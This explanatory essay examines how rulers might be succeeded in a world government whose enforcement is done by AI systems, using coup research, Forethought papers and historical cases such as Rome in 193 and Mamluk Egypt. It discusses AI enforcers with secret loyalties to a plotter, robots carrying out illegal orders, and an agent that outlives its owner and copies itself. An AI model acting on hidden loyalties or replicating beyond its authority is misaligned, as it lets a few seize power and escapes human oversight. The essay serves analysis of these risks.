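# Succession in a human world government enforced by AI systems

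## Replacing a ruler when machines enforce the orders

A human world government is a single government over the whole Earth in which people make the decisions. It could keep order through AI enforcers instead of soldiers and police. These enforcers would be AI systems, together with the weapons, robots and surveillance they run. Succession would then depend on whose orders the enforcers obey.

Suppose the ruler dies and two people claim the office by the next morning. The deputy has a signed paper in which the ruler named the deputy as heir. The chair of the governing council calls the paper a forgery, and the council has already voted for the chair. Each claimant orders the AI enforcers to guard the palace and arrest the other. The enforcers could side with the deputy, side with the chair, split, or do nothing. No army is left to overrule them, and there are no foreign countries to take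 a side.

Both claimants appeal to a succession rule, which determines who rules next. The successor may be decided by birth (hereditary), by the ruler's choice (designated) or by a vote (elective). The deputy relies on designation and the chair on election, so they disagree about which rule holds as well as about the facts. Even under a clear rule, a named heir strong enough to take over safely is also strong enough to take over early, which political scientists call the crown prince problem.

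### Why soldiers settle disputed successions

A succession rule takes effect only if people enforce it. A claimant needs them to guard buildings, make arrests and perhaps shoot, and they can refuse. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, held that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like cattle, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". That opinion was partly about the guards' interests and partly about who had a right to command.

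The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how thousands of armed people arrive at one opinion in a few hours during coups, when soldiers face much the same choice between two sets of orders. His book *Seizing Power* draws on coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and on hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's review, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game in which each soldier wants to do what the other soldiers are going to do. The historian Danny Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed backed the side they expected to win and said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

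A simple calculation, which is not Singh's own model, illustrates how expectations can outweigh preferences. Suppose a soldier prefers claimant A. Standing by A is worth *g* to the soldier whoever wins, and ending up on the losing side is worth −*L*. If the soldier thinks B will win with probability *q*, then backing A is worth *g* − *qL*, and backing B is worth −(1 − *q*)*L*. The soldier therefore stands by A only while *q* is below 1/2 + *g*/(2*L*). If *L* is ten times *g*, the soldier deserts A once B's chances pass 55 per cent. Plotters seize radio stations because a claimant who can convince soldiers that he will win does not need to be popular.

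Orbach accepts the mechanism but thinks that Singh leaves out too much. In the plot of July 1944 against Hitler, the conspirators and their opponents agreed that German soldiers would not follow the generals while Hitler lived, and the plot failed once it was clear that he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers lost their remaining support when the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In the sum above, *g* was at least as large as *L* for many of these men, so no forecast of who would win could change their choice. Soldiers can therefore settle a succession through their guesses about one another or through their beliefs about what is right, and both can change within hours.

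The same dependence on soldiers restrains a ruler already in office. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two restraints. A government that badly mistreats its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, risks that they will overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as whole organizations or as individuals. Such refusals, like moves to a rival, are called defection. Rulers have long feared it, because guards strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to remove one (the guardianship dilemma).

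### The argument that AI could end defection

Kulveit and colleagues expect both restraints to weaken as states automate their forces. Two works from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, extend this argument.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They say lock-in happens at a given time if an important feature of the long-run future was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterward. No government has come close to lasting millions of years, so they examine the causes of past instability and ask which would remain after AGI.

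Ageing and death are among those causes, because a new leader may want different things from the old one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are unsure how much this has mattered. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg, who estimates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Either way, they think this cause could disappear. Medicine might end ageing, and an AI system need not age and can exist in many copies, so an accident or assassination would not end it.

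Internal rebellion is another cause, and they divide it into two kinds. Some rebellions succeed because essential supporters of the state, such as the army, start them or allow them to proceed. Replacing those supporters with AGI systems that share the regime's goals would prevent this kind. Other rebellions succeed even though the supporters resist, and a large enough gap in power between the regime and the population would prevent those too.

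The argument applies only partly to a government of human beings. Automation would remove the risk of the army revolting, but the ruler would still die unless medicine prevented it, and enforcers that never die do not provide a successor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a possibility that fits this case well, an institution whose values depend only on certain people's decisions. In a world government of that kind, almost everything would depend on who those people are, and a succession changes who they are.

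Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, deals with how someone might seize power in the first place. Even a dictator now relies on many people, whose allegiance the dictator has to earn and keep. An AI workforce could be loyal to one person only. The three do not expect this by default, since there would be pressure to make military AI follow the law. They worry because heads of state already have a formal claim to command, because a crisis cuts scrutiny short, and because correct behaviour is hard to specify. In one of their scenarios a military buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. The three also ask what an AI system should do when different authorities disagree about what is legal, and give no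 general answer. (They treat secret loyalties as well, where a system serves somebody other than its apparent master.)

Both arguments depend on AI far more capable than any that existed when they were written, deployed throughout the forces. A permanent regime needs enforcers that stay aligned, meaning that they keep pursuing the goals their makers intended, for as long as the regime lasts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that nobody had solved this problem in 2023. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve it, but they rank this step among the less certain parts of their case and claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. A coup needs much less obedience. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a leader could take power with AI that merely seems loyal, and lose that power to the AI later.

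For a succession to work, the AI enforcers must still be obedient when the ruler dies, perhaps decades after they were installed, and must then transfer their obedience to the successor. Perfect loyalty to one person does not include that transfer and may even prevent it.

Some writers doubt that the machines would be obedient. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that machines cannot be loyal because they lack the psychology that makes human agents act loyally or fear punishment, and that in the long run AI makes authoritarian states less secure. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from it alone, since a machine without loyalty could still obey only the right person, as a lock opens only to the right key. The stronger part of the objection is that these systems may develop in ways that nobody can predict or sanction. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) makes the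 related point that AI adds to a state's capacity for coercion but leaves its leaders dependent on the AI agents and their providers.

### What disappears along with other countries

Writing on Econlib in 2005, Caplan argued that the two great dangers for anyone who fears lasting totalitarian rule are technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and political movement towards a world government. He reasoned that a totalitarian state with freer neighbours has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall behind, and that what they see there demoralizes them. He later put the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within a thousand years at 5 per cent. The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, which reports this figure in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, thinks the risk is much lower.

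Caplan's "problem of succession" is mostly about what the successor believes, and AI enforcers do little to determine that. If an heir privately wanted reform, the machines that had enforced the previous ruler's terror would enforce the reform just as reliably, and there would be no generals to object. A world government would make such an heir less likely, because there would be no better-run country to learn from.

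*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government is one possible type. Bostrom lists several protections against an ordinary state going bad that would not operate in a bad singleton: other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and more flourishing societies may inspire a revolt. Under his definition, a world government with two claimants and divided enforcers stops being a singleton until one claimant wins, because it has no single agency at the top.

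Outside states affect succession disputes in three ways. First, they offer exile. A loser who can leave has less reason to fight to the end, and a winner has less reason to kill someone who has left. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Losing that option is even more serious for a defeated claimant. Second, outside states back claimants with money, weapons or troops, which can keep a weak claim alive for years. Third, they recognize governments by choosing whose ambassadors to receive and whose signature releases the country's money abroad.

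Recognition works partly as a signal. It changes *q* in the arithmetic above, because soldiers and officials who see foreign governments back one claimant revise their guess about who will win. With no foreign governments and no soldiers, nobody is left to send the signal or act on it. One advantage is that no neighbour could use the vacancy to invade, or arm the losing side and turn a three-day quarrel into a civil war.

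### How enforcers could decide whom to obey

When machines replace soldiers, a test that somebody wrote in advance takes the place of what Hume called opinion. That test is called authorization here, and it comes in four kinds. The right-hand column of the table shows how each kind applies to the deputy and the chair.

| Authorization | Whose orders the enforcers carry out | The morning after the death |
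|---|---|---|
| Personal | Those of one named, identified human being | The enforcers check each claimant's face and voice, and neither matches the dead ruler's |
| Credential | Those of anyone who presents the right code or device | The deputy has taken the key from the ruler's bedside, and the enforcers obey the deputy |
| Office | Those of the person they judge to hold the office lawfully | The enforcers examine the paper and the vote, and find for the chair |
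| Quorum | Orders that at least *k* of *n* holders approve | Five of nine council members approve the chair's order, and five is enough |

A government could combine these tests, for instance by requiring both a code and a lawful office, but it would need some test. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a state that automates its military also builds in whom that military will back in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone thought about it. Davidson suggests one possible version of office authorization, in which the AI follows the ruling it predicts the highest court would make if the judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is there because the judges might have joined the plot.

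A transfer of power can fail in four ways. First, the enforcers may accept nobody. This happens under personal authorization if the ruler registered no heir, and under a quorum if too many holders die at once. With nine holders and a threshold of five, for example, five deaths would leave too few holders to approve anything. Inaction by the enforcers can also help a plotter. Davidson thinks that if a tenth of an AI military were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest defaulted to inaction in a crisis, that tenth would be enough to seize power.

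The enforcers may accept two people as ruler at once. This happens when two copies of a code exist, or when enforcers interpret the same law differently. It can also happen when an order needs approval from *k* of *n* holders and *k* is no more than half of *n*, because two separate groups can then each reach the threshold and issue opposite orders. A threshold above half prevents this, as long as no holder approves both orders.

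AI enforcers may accept someone whom the succession rule excludes. The simplest case is a thief who has the code they obey. A subtler one is a forger who deceives enforcers that judge who lawfully holds office. Human soldiers have often backed the wrong person too, but they can change their minds later, whereas enforcers that obey a code will keep obeying the thief until someone changes it.

A dead ruler's orders may stay in force. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction written as a technical standard from 2035, describes a small-scale version in which an AI agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can switch off, outlives its human owner and goes on trading, hiring and copying itself. AI enforcers with standing orders could likewise keep carrying them out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime might take a snapshot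 of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. If the model is loyal to a particular person, each new copy would still be loyal to that person after their death.

This failure can occur even when the AI systems accept nobody as the new ruler. The public might not notice it, since patrols and arrests would continue as before, but nobody would be able to change the orders. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the prospect of "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents detect and punish even the most minor offences, and warns that it could end civil disobedience and obstruct efforts to reform the law. If the orders came from a dead ruler, there would also be no living person with the authority to repeal them.

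### Replaying old successions

Nobody has ever succeeded to the leadership of a world government, or of a state whose forces were all machines, so the historical evidence comes from successions that human soldiers settled. A replay is a thought experiment that keeps the facts of a real succession up to the moment of the vacancy, then replaces the soldiers with AI enforcers and removes all outside states. The aim is to work out who commands the next morning, whether a rival can still gain command, and what ends the dispute.

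In August 1991, a committee of senior officials in Moscow announced that Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, had taken over. According to Singh, as summarized by Orbach, the committee had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the committee in great numbers. The committee became almost certain that its troops would disobey, called off the attack on the parliament, and collapsed soon afterwards.

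Yeltsin's campaign would not work on AI enforcers, because other desertions would not influence them. Under personal authorization they would still obey Gorbachev, if he could reach them from house arrest. Under credential authorization they would obey whoever had the codes, and under office authorization their response would depend on whether they accepted the claim that Gorbachev was ill. A rival could gain command only through the test the enforcers use to decide whom to obey, which might mean freeing Gorbachev, stealing a code or finding a doctor to report truthfully on his health. The dispute would end when the enforcers accepted someone, perhaps within minutes, whereas the real one lasted three days, during which the committee lost its nerve.

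Replays are thought experiments and don't provide evidence. Their results depend heavily on the kind of authorization, which no historical ruler ever chose, so a fair replay has to try more than one. They assume that the machines obey reliably, which sceptics dispute. They also hold fixed some facts that the machines would have changed. A ruler with no reason to fear the army would have treated heirs and generals differently for years before the vacancy, and Gorbachev's rivals might never have been in a position to form a committee. A replay can identify the fact that would decide a dispute, such as a doctor's report or the location of a key, but finding out how a real AI system would handle that fact requires experiments.

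## How autocrats have lost office since 1946

Between 1946 and 2008, autocrats' own colleagues removed more of them than crowds, assassins and foreign armies combined. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day in that period and then lost it by nonconstitutional means, which covers any exit except a natural death or a procedure the constitution prescribes, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish the cause in 303 cases. The last column of the table is this report's guess, not Svolik's, at what would happen to each route under AI enforcers, with no outside states.

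| How the leader fell | Leaders | With AI enforcers and no outside states |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | Possible only if the insiders can pass the enforcers' test |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Very unlikely, since the enforcers would not refuse to act against a crowd |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | Possible, but the ruler would have much less reason to resign |
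| Assassination | 20 | Possible, though surveillance would make it harder |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Impossible |

Svolik calls every forced removal by insiders a coup d'état, whether or not soldiers led it. He counts both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the overthrow of Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah by officers in 1966. Coups are still the most common way autocrats lost office when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

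The 205 coups are 68 per cent of the nonconstitutional exits whose cause is known, a count that excludes rulers who died of natural causes or left on schedule. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) reports from Svolik's data that a majority of all exits were nonconstitutional, so insiders were behind at least a third of the total. The coding also takes judgement. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him through the party's own committees, and a coder who looked only at procedure might have called his exit constitutional.

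The outcome of uprisings also depended on armed people. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest. The army's defection decided the conflict, though Svolik treats it as the classic one between a regime and the masses.

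Svolik argues that the coups happen because a dictatorship has no independent authority to enforce a bargain between the dictator and his allies. If he takes more power than they agreed, their only real deterrent is the threat to replace him. That threat usually keeps him roughly in check. Occasionally a dictator succeeds in several such power grabs, and his allies become too weak to threaten him. Svolik calls this ruler an established autocrat and expects him to lose office for reasons unrelated to his inner circle. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein. A ruler whom AI enforcers obeyed personally would be an established autocrat from the first day, and natural death would be the only one of these three causes still likely to remove him.

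Later data fit this account. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Of the leaders who lasted 20 years or more, 31 per cent died in office, 24 per cent fell to revolts and only 10 per cent fell to coups. Among long-serving leaders who had concentrated power in their own hands, 40 per cent died in office, and the share rose to half for those aged 65 or over. The rulers who died in office also had elites that agreed on using repression, an agreement that AI enforcers would make unnecessary.

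These percentages do not prove that time in office makes a ruler safer. Vulnerable rulers fall early, so rulers who last 20 years are mostly those who were strong to begin with. They are also older, and so more likely to die.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recorded whoever really ruled, so they count Vladimir Putin as Russia's leader even from 2008 to 2012, when Dmitry Medvedev was president. Under office authorization, enforcers would have obeyed Medvedev because he held the title.

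### What followed when dictators died

For an earlier article, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, examined what death in office does to a regime. Their data covered all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They compared these cases with transitions of every other kind, including coups, revolts and term limits, and gave the main results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

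| | After a death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup during the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Average time the leader had held office | 16 years | 7 years |

A regime here means the group in power and its rules for governing. It can survive even when policy changes a lot, and repression tended to ease in the five years after a long-serving ruler left.

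The gap between the two columns makes a ruler's death look less destabilizing than it is. Coups and revolts happen because a regime is already in trouble, and some are attempts to end it, so it would be fairer to compare the year of a death with an ordinary year in a similar regime. The rulers who died in office had also lasted more than twice as long on average as those who were ousted, which suggests that their regimes were more stable to begin with. Still, the regime survived the first year after a ruler's death in about seven cases out of eight, which counts against the common belief that a dictator's death usually brings chaos.

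Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this by the interests of the elite, who had chosen to support the ruler until the end and would endanger their shared privileges by fighting among themselves. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over under the constitution. The prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, became interim president instead, and the regime survived.

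That quiet arrangement might have failed with AI enforcers under office authorization. Enforcers that followed the constitution would have accepted the chairman, so the elite would have needed him to stand aside in a way the enforcers recognized as lawful. Under credential authorization, the elite's preference would have mattered only if one of its members had the code. Elites would also have less reason to compromise. They compromise partly because they fear that a public quarrel may let protesters or rival officers bring down the whole regime, and AI enforcers would remove much of that danger.

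Highly personalized dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, collapsed in 22 per cent of cases when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of dictatorships with stronger institutions. The first group is probably closer to a government with AI enforcers, because its ruler can do without many of the supporters whom even a personal dictator now needs. The comparison is still loose. "Collapse" in these data means that another group took power, while the equivalent in a world government with AI enforcers might be a regime that keeps running with nobody in command.

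### Whether succession rules prevent coups

A ruler can try to prepare for the transfer of power by writing a succession rule into the constitution. In 1952 John Herz described the crown prince problem, in which a chosen successor may become a threat to the ruler, but more recent work mostly finds that succession rules protect the ruler.

In *Countering Coups* (2017), Frantz and Stein found that dictators with institutionalized succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They argue that these rules give some members of the elite more to gain by waiting their turn than by plotting, which leaves a plotter with fewer partners. Since calm regimes might be more likely to adopt such rules in the first place, they also used instrumental variables. In this method, researchers look for a factor that makes a rule more likely but has no other connection with coups, and use only the differences in rules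 that this factor produces. The result is reliable only if there is no other connection, which is hard to verify.

The political scientist Anne Meng argues in *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) that a succession rule must allow the incumbent to leave peacefully, which requires a low risk of coups, and the successor to take over peacefully. She found that African autocracies that formally named the vice president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions, but that naming someone without a power base did not help. A vice president has resources that deter other factions from challenging the procedure.

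An earlier version of Meng's study, *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes* (2017), covered 47 African countries from 1960 to 2005. Regimes with formal rules and a clear successor got through more than one succession more often than others. In worldwide data from 1946 to 2015, she found that hereditary successions were very rare and that having a ruling party weakly predicted a peaceful transfer.

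The reliability of these findings depends on which rulers adopt succession rules. Meng thinks that rulers who expect a violent transition have the most reason to adopt them. If so, a simple comparison understates the rules' effect, because they are adopted in the hardest cases. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, argues that secure rulers adopt them, because only a secure ruler can safely have an heir. If that is right, the comparison overstates the rules' effect, and their apparent benefit could be spurious.

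Sharman tested this by training a machine-learning model to estimate the risk of a coup in 2,400 country-years across 103 countries. Vice presidents were less common where the estimated risk was higher. This supports Sharman's argument, though the same correlation could appear if having a vice president lowered the risk.

Even if succession rules work, they may not stop every kind of coup. Plotters who want to replace the whole regime gain nothing from a place in its line of succession. The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* applies this argument to ruling parties and legislatures, which give such plotters no peaceful way to get what they want. Choosing an heir can also provoke the people the ruler passes over. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe appeared to be preparing for his wife, Grace, to succeed him, and the army ousted him. If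 Mugabe had had loyal AI enforcers, the generals could not have done that, and Grace Mugabe would probably have succeeded him, provided the enforcers had a way to accept her.

AI enforcers would make Meng's first problem much smaller, because a ruler whom nobody can overthrow doesn't need a succession rule to deter coups. Her second problem would remain in another form. An heir who relies on human enforcers needs a power base before the vacancy, but AI enforcers could withhold all power from a registered heir until the ruler was dead, then transfer it at once. That would weaken the crown prince problem without removing it, since an heir could still gain by arranging the ruler's death or faking evidence of it.

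### How long a ruler would last if nobody could remove them

Anders Sandberg used the same kind of record to estimate that ending ageing would lengthen the average dictatorship by only about four years, from about 12 to about 16. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies a ruler's chance of losing power at any moment, and then used it to describe a world in which rulers do not age. He discussed the estimate on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he disagreed with the previous guest, Bryan Caplan, who had put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 per cent. Sandberg said that few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the ambitious people around them.

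One reply is that the average matters less than the exceptions. Suppose that 98 out of 100 ageless dictators last 16 years and the other two last 1,000. The average is then about 36 years, and those two account for more than half of all the dictators' time in power. Historical data cannot rule this out. Half of the dictators of 1946 to 2008 lasted three and a half years or less, and even the longest reigns ended within about 50 years. Reigns of that length are too short to show whether a few rulers had a one in a thousand chance of removal each year or none at all.

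A more basic difficulty is that AI enforcers would change the risk of removal, which keeps Sandberg's figure low. To estimate that risk roughly, suppose a ruler's annual risks of removal, *r*, and death, *d*, stay constant. The average reign is then 1/(*r* + *d*) years. Without ageing, *d* is close to zero and the average is 16 years, so *r* is 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. With ageing, the average is 12 years, so *r* + *d* is 1/12, or 8.33 per cent, which leaves about 2.1 per cent for *d*.

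| | Yearly risk of removal | Yearly risk of death | Average reign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators as they have been | 6.25% | 2.1% | 12 years |
| No ageing | 6.25% | about 0 | 16 years |
| No removal | 0 | 2.1% | 48 years |
| No removal or ageing, only accidents | 0 | 0.05% | 2,000 years |

Three out of four exits in the top row are removals, so a dictator who is spared death from old age is usually removed by a rival soon afterwards, and ending ageing adds only four years to a reign. Once removal is impossible, old age is almost the only thing that ends a reign, so ending ageing adds nearly 2,000 years. Sandberg's estimate could be exactly right for the dictators he studied and still be of very little use for predicting how long a ruler with AI enforcers would last.

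Treating the risks as constant is a simplification. The risk of death rises with age, so somebody who takes power at 50 is unlikely to reign for 48 years. A reign of 30 or 35 years would be more realistic, which makes the increase to 2,000 years even larger. The risk of removal also varies. According to Sandberg, it is high for a new ruler, falls as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of ageing.

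The average reign of 2,000 years assumes a fatal accident risk of one in 2,000 a year, and doubling that risk would halve it. The figure is even more sensitive to any remaining chance of removal. If rivals had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of stealing a code or winning over a quorum, the average would drop to about 180 years. The calculation counts every exit except death as removal, so setting removal to zero also assumes that rulers never choose to leave.

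Both risks may already have been falling. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Jacob Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup attributes the rise mainly to dictators living longer and having better strategies for staying in power, rather than to older people taking office.

### Rarer transfers with more at stake

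In 2016 the world had 55 dictatorships, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's count. With average reigns of 12 years, a group of that size would change leaders four or five times a year. A world government whose rulers reigned for 48 years would change leaders about twice a century. Few people would have seen a transfer before, and the procedure for it might have gone unused for decades. Each change would also decide who ruled everyone, whereas a bad successor in one of the 55 countries leaves the other 54 as they were.

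Nearly all of these transfers would follow a ruler's death, incapacity or own choice. Coups have sometimes removed incapacitated rulers, because an elite that fears what will happen when an ailing ruler dies may act first. Under personal authorization nobody could carry out such a coup, and a ruler with dementia would keep command of the enforcers for as long as they recognized the ruler's face and voice. Any other arrangement needs someone who can declare the ruler unfit and have the enforcers accept it, and that person could also depose a healthy ruler.

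Leaving office by choice would be dangerous for a world ruler. In 2019, after 29 years in power, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency of Kazakhstan to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but kept the chair of the Security Council. During the protests of January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of Nazarbayev's allies, and the elite quickly declared loyalty to Tokayev. A retiring world ruler could keep control of the AI enforcers, but then the successor would not really rule. Handing over control would leave the retired ruler dependent on the successor's goodwill, with no foreign country to flee to, so many rulers would prefer to die in office.

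A fixed term avoids this choice if the enforcers apply it, since under office authorization they would stop obeying a ruler on the day the term ended. Human institutions have enforced term limits less reliably. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third of them tried to get round the limit, and about half of those attempts succeeded. Some rulers have extended their rule by changing the constitution, as Putin did in 2020. Enforcers that accepted any properly passed amendment would accept one like Putin's and protect the ruler for the extra years.

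## Soldiers bound to one master: Rome in 193 and Egypt in 1277

Rulers who distrust their armies have often kept a smaller force that depends on them for everything. Roman emperors had the Praetorian Guard. Medieval Muslim rulers bought boys as slaves, many of them Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, trained them as cavalry and then freed them to serve the man who had bought them. These soldiers were called mamluks, from the Arabic for "owned", and the Ottoman sultans later raised their janissaries in a similar way. Few human forces have come closer to AI enforcers built for loyalty, but the guard and the mamluks both failed at a succession. The guard killed an emperor in 193 and sold his place, and after the Egyptian sultan Baybars died in 1277, his fellow mamluks removed two of his sons from the throne in less than three years.

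### How the guard sold an empire

Conspirators killed the emperor Commodus at the end of 192, and Pertinax replaced him. The senator Cassius Dio, who witnessed some of what followed, describes it in his *Roman History* (translated 1927). Pertinax went to the guard's camp before he went to the Senate, and promised each man 12,000 sesterces. The guards accepted him, but they disliked his remark that he would put distressing things right, which they took as a threat to the privileges Commodus had given them. He did soon stop them from plundering. The treasury held only a million sesterces, so he raised the money for the guards by selling Commodus's possessions.

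The guard's commander, Laetus, helped to put Pertinax on the throne and turned against him when he did not get what he wanted. Laetus began executing guardsmen and pretended that the emperor had ordered it. The others feared that they would be next, and two hundred of them marched into the palace with drawn swords, through doors that the porters had opened for them. Pertinax had cavalry and a night watch at hand who could probably have killed the intruders, but he went out to talk to them instead. The men looked at the ground and put their swords away, but then one of them ran forward and struck him, and the rest joined in, killing him after a reign of 87 days.

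Pertinax had sent his father-in-law, Sulpicianus, to calm the camp, but Sulpicianus now tried to get the throne for himself. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, arrived at the gate and bid against him. Soldiers carried the bids back and forth until the price reached 20,000 sesterces a man. Julianus then added 5,000 at once, shouting the figure and showing it on his fingers. At 25,000 a man, the money Pertinax had found in the treasury would have paid forty soldiers.

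Ancient writers disagree about how much the money mattered. In Cassius Dio's account, the guards also feared that Sulpicianus would avenge his son-in-law, a fear Julianus had encouraged. In *Didius Julianus*, part of a later collection of imperial biographies called the *Historia Augusta*, Julianus wins by giving that warning and by promising on placards to restore Commodus's good name. Herodian's *History of the Emperors* combines the fear of revenge, the promise about Commodus and the gold. AI enforcers would not want gold, but anyone who helps to kill a ruler has reason to fear the next one, including human plotters who use AI enforcers.

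The Senate confirmed Julianus the same evening, with armed guards inside the chamber. Ordinary Romans fought the soldiers in the streets, occupied the Circus for a night and a day, and shouted for Pescennius Niger, the governor of Syria, to rescue them. Niger, Clodius Albinus in Britain and Septimius Severus in Pannonia, on the Danube, each commanded three legions, and all three governors wanted the empire. Severus was the nearest to Rome. He kept Albinus from opposing him by naming him Caesar, or junior partner, and marched on the city.

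Julianus built a rampart, hung strong doors on the palace and brought out war elephants, which threw off their drivers. The men he sent to stop Severus changed sides. The guards, used to an easy life in the city, soon tired of digging. Severus wrote to them that they would not be harmed if they kept the peace and handed over Pertinax's killers, and they arrested the killers. The Senate then sentenced Julianus to death, 66 days into his reign, and named Severus emperor.

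Severus executed the killers. According to Cassius Dio, he then summoned the other guardsmen, surrounded them with his own troops, took their weapons and horses, and banished them from Rome. He filled the guard with men from all the legions, whereas earlier emperors had recruited only from Italy and a few provinces. The new guards were better soldiers and owed their places to Severus, but they could still kill an emperor who disappointed them.

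### Why Baybars's soldiers did not serve his sons

Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt who had bought the mamluk regiment known as the Bahris, died in 1249. A few months later the Bahris murdered his son and heir, which brought the mamluks to power. *The Dynastic Impulse* (Broadbridge 2024) argues that these men nevertheless hoped to found ordinary dynasties of their own. Baybars, a Bahri, took the throne in 1260 after helping to murder the previous sultan. In 1264 he proclaimed his son Berke Khan his heir, though the boy was only about four.

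Baybars worked hard to bind his commanders to his young son, Berke Khan. The ceremonies for an heir included a procession through Cairo under the royal parasol, with commanders walking ahead, and an oath of loyalty. A written diploma declared that only Baybars or his son could hold authority in his lands. In 1276 Berke Khan married a daughter of Qalawun, a leading commander who had been a slave of al-Salih alongside Baybars.

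Baybars died in Damascus the following year, while his son Berke Khan was in Cairo. The deputy sultan, Bilik, agreed with the other commanders there to hide the death, and Berke Khan took over without a fight. Bilik died soon afterwards. Broadbridge reports an allegation that Berke Khan's mother poisoned him because she saw him as a rival to her son.

The new sultan was about 17 and began replacing his father's men with mamluks of his own. According to Wikipedia's *Al-Said Barakah*, he sent Qalawun and another powerful commander, Baysari, to raid the north in 1279 with 10,000 troops each, and planned to arrest them when they came back. A fellow commander warned them, and on their return they forced Berke Khan to abdicate. His brother Sulamish, aged seven, replaced him, with Qalawun as guardian. About three months later Qalawun made himself sultan.

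A mamluk was loyal to the man who had bought, trained and freed him, and to the comrades who had trained alongside him. Berke Khan inherited the throne from his father, Baybars, but had no such bond with his father's soldiers. Baybars's own regiment was bound to the son only by an oath, and Qalawun had never belonged to Baybars, whom he had served as a colleague. Berke Khan could trust only the soldiers he had chosen himself, and he could promote them only by taking posts away from older men who commanded far more troops. He did so to protect himself, and this gave the older men their reason to depose him.

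Later sultans had the same trouble. Of the first thirteen, only Baybars and Qalawun escaped both deposition and murder. After 1382 a sultan usually left the throne to his son, and the army usually removed the son within a year. A caliph in Cairo used the maxim "Kingship is childless" (Bauden, 2009, *The Sons of al-Nasir Muhammad and the Politics of Puppets*).

Yet the mamluks had no rule against sons inheriting the sultanate. Qalawun's descendants held the title for most of the century after his death, although from 1341 the commanders controlled most of them. Levanoni (1994), in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate*, describes the mamluks' attitude to succession as ambiguous, and historians still disagree about it. She cites David Ayalon, who found no mention in the sultanate's history of an intention to make the office non-hereditary. If Ayalon is right, the commanders accepted heredity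 in principle but turned against particular heirs who threatened them or were too weak to resist.

### Reigns in Western Europe and the Muslim world

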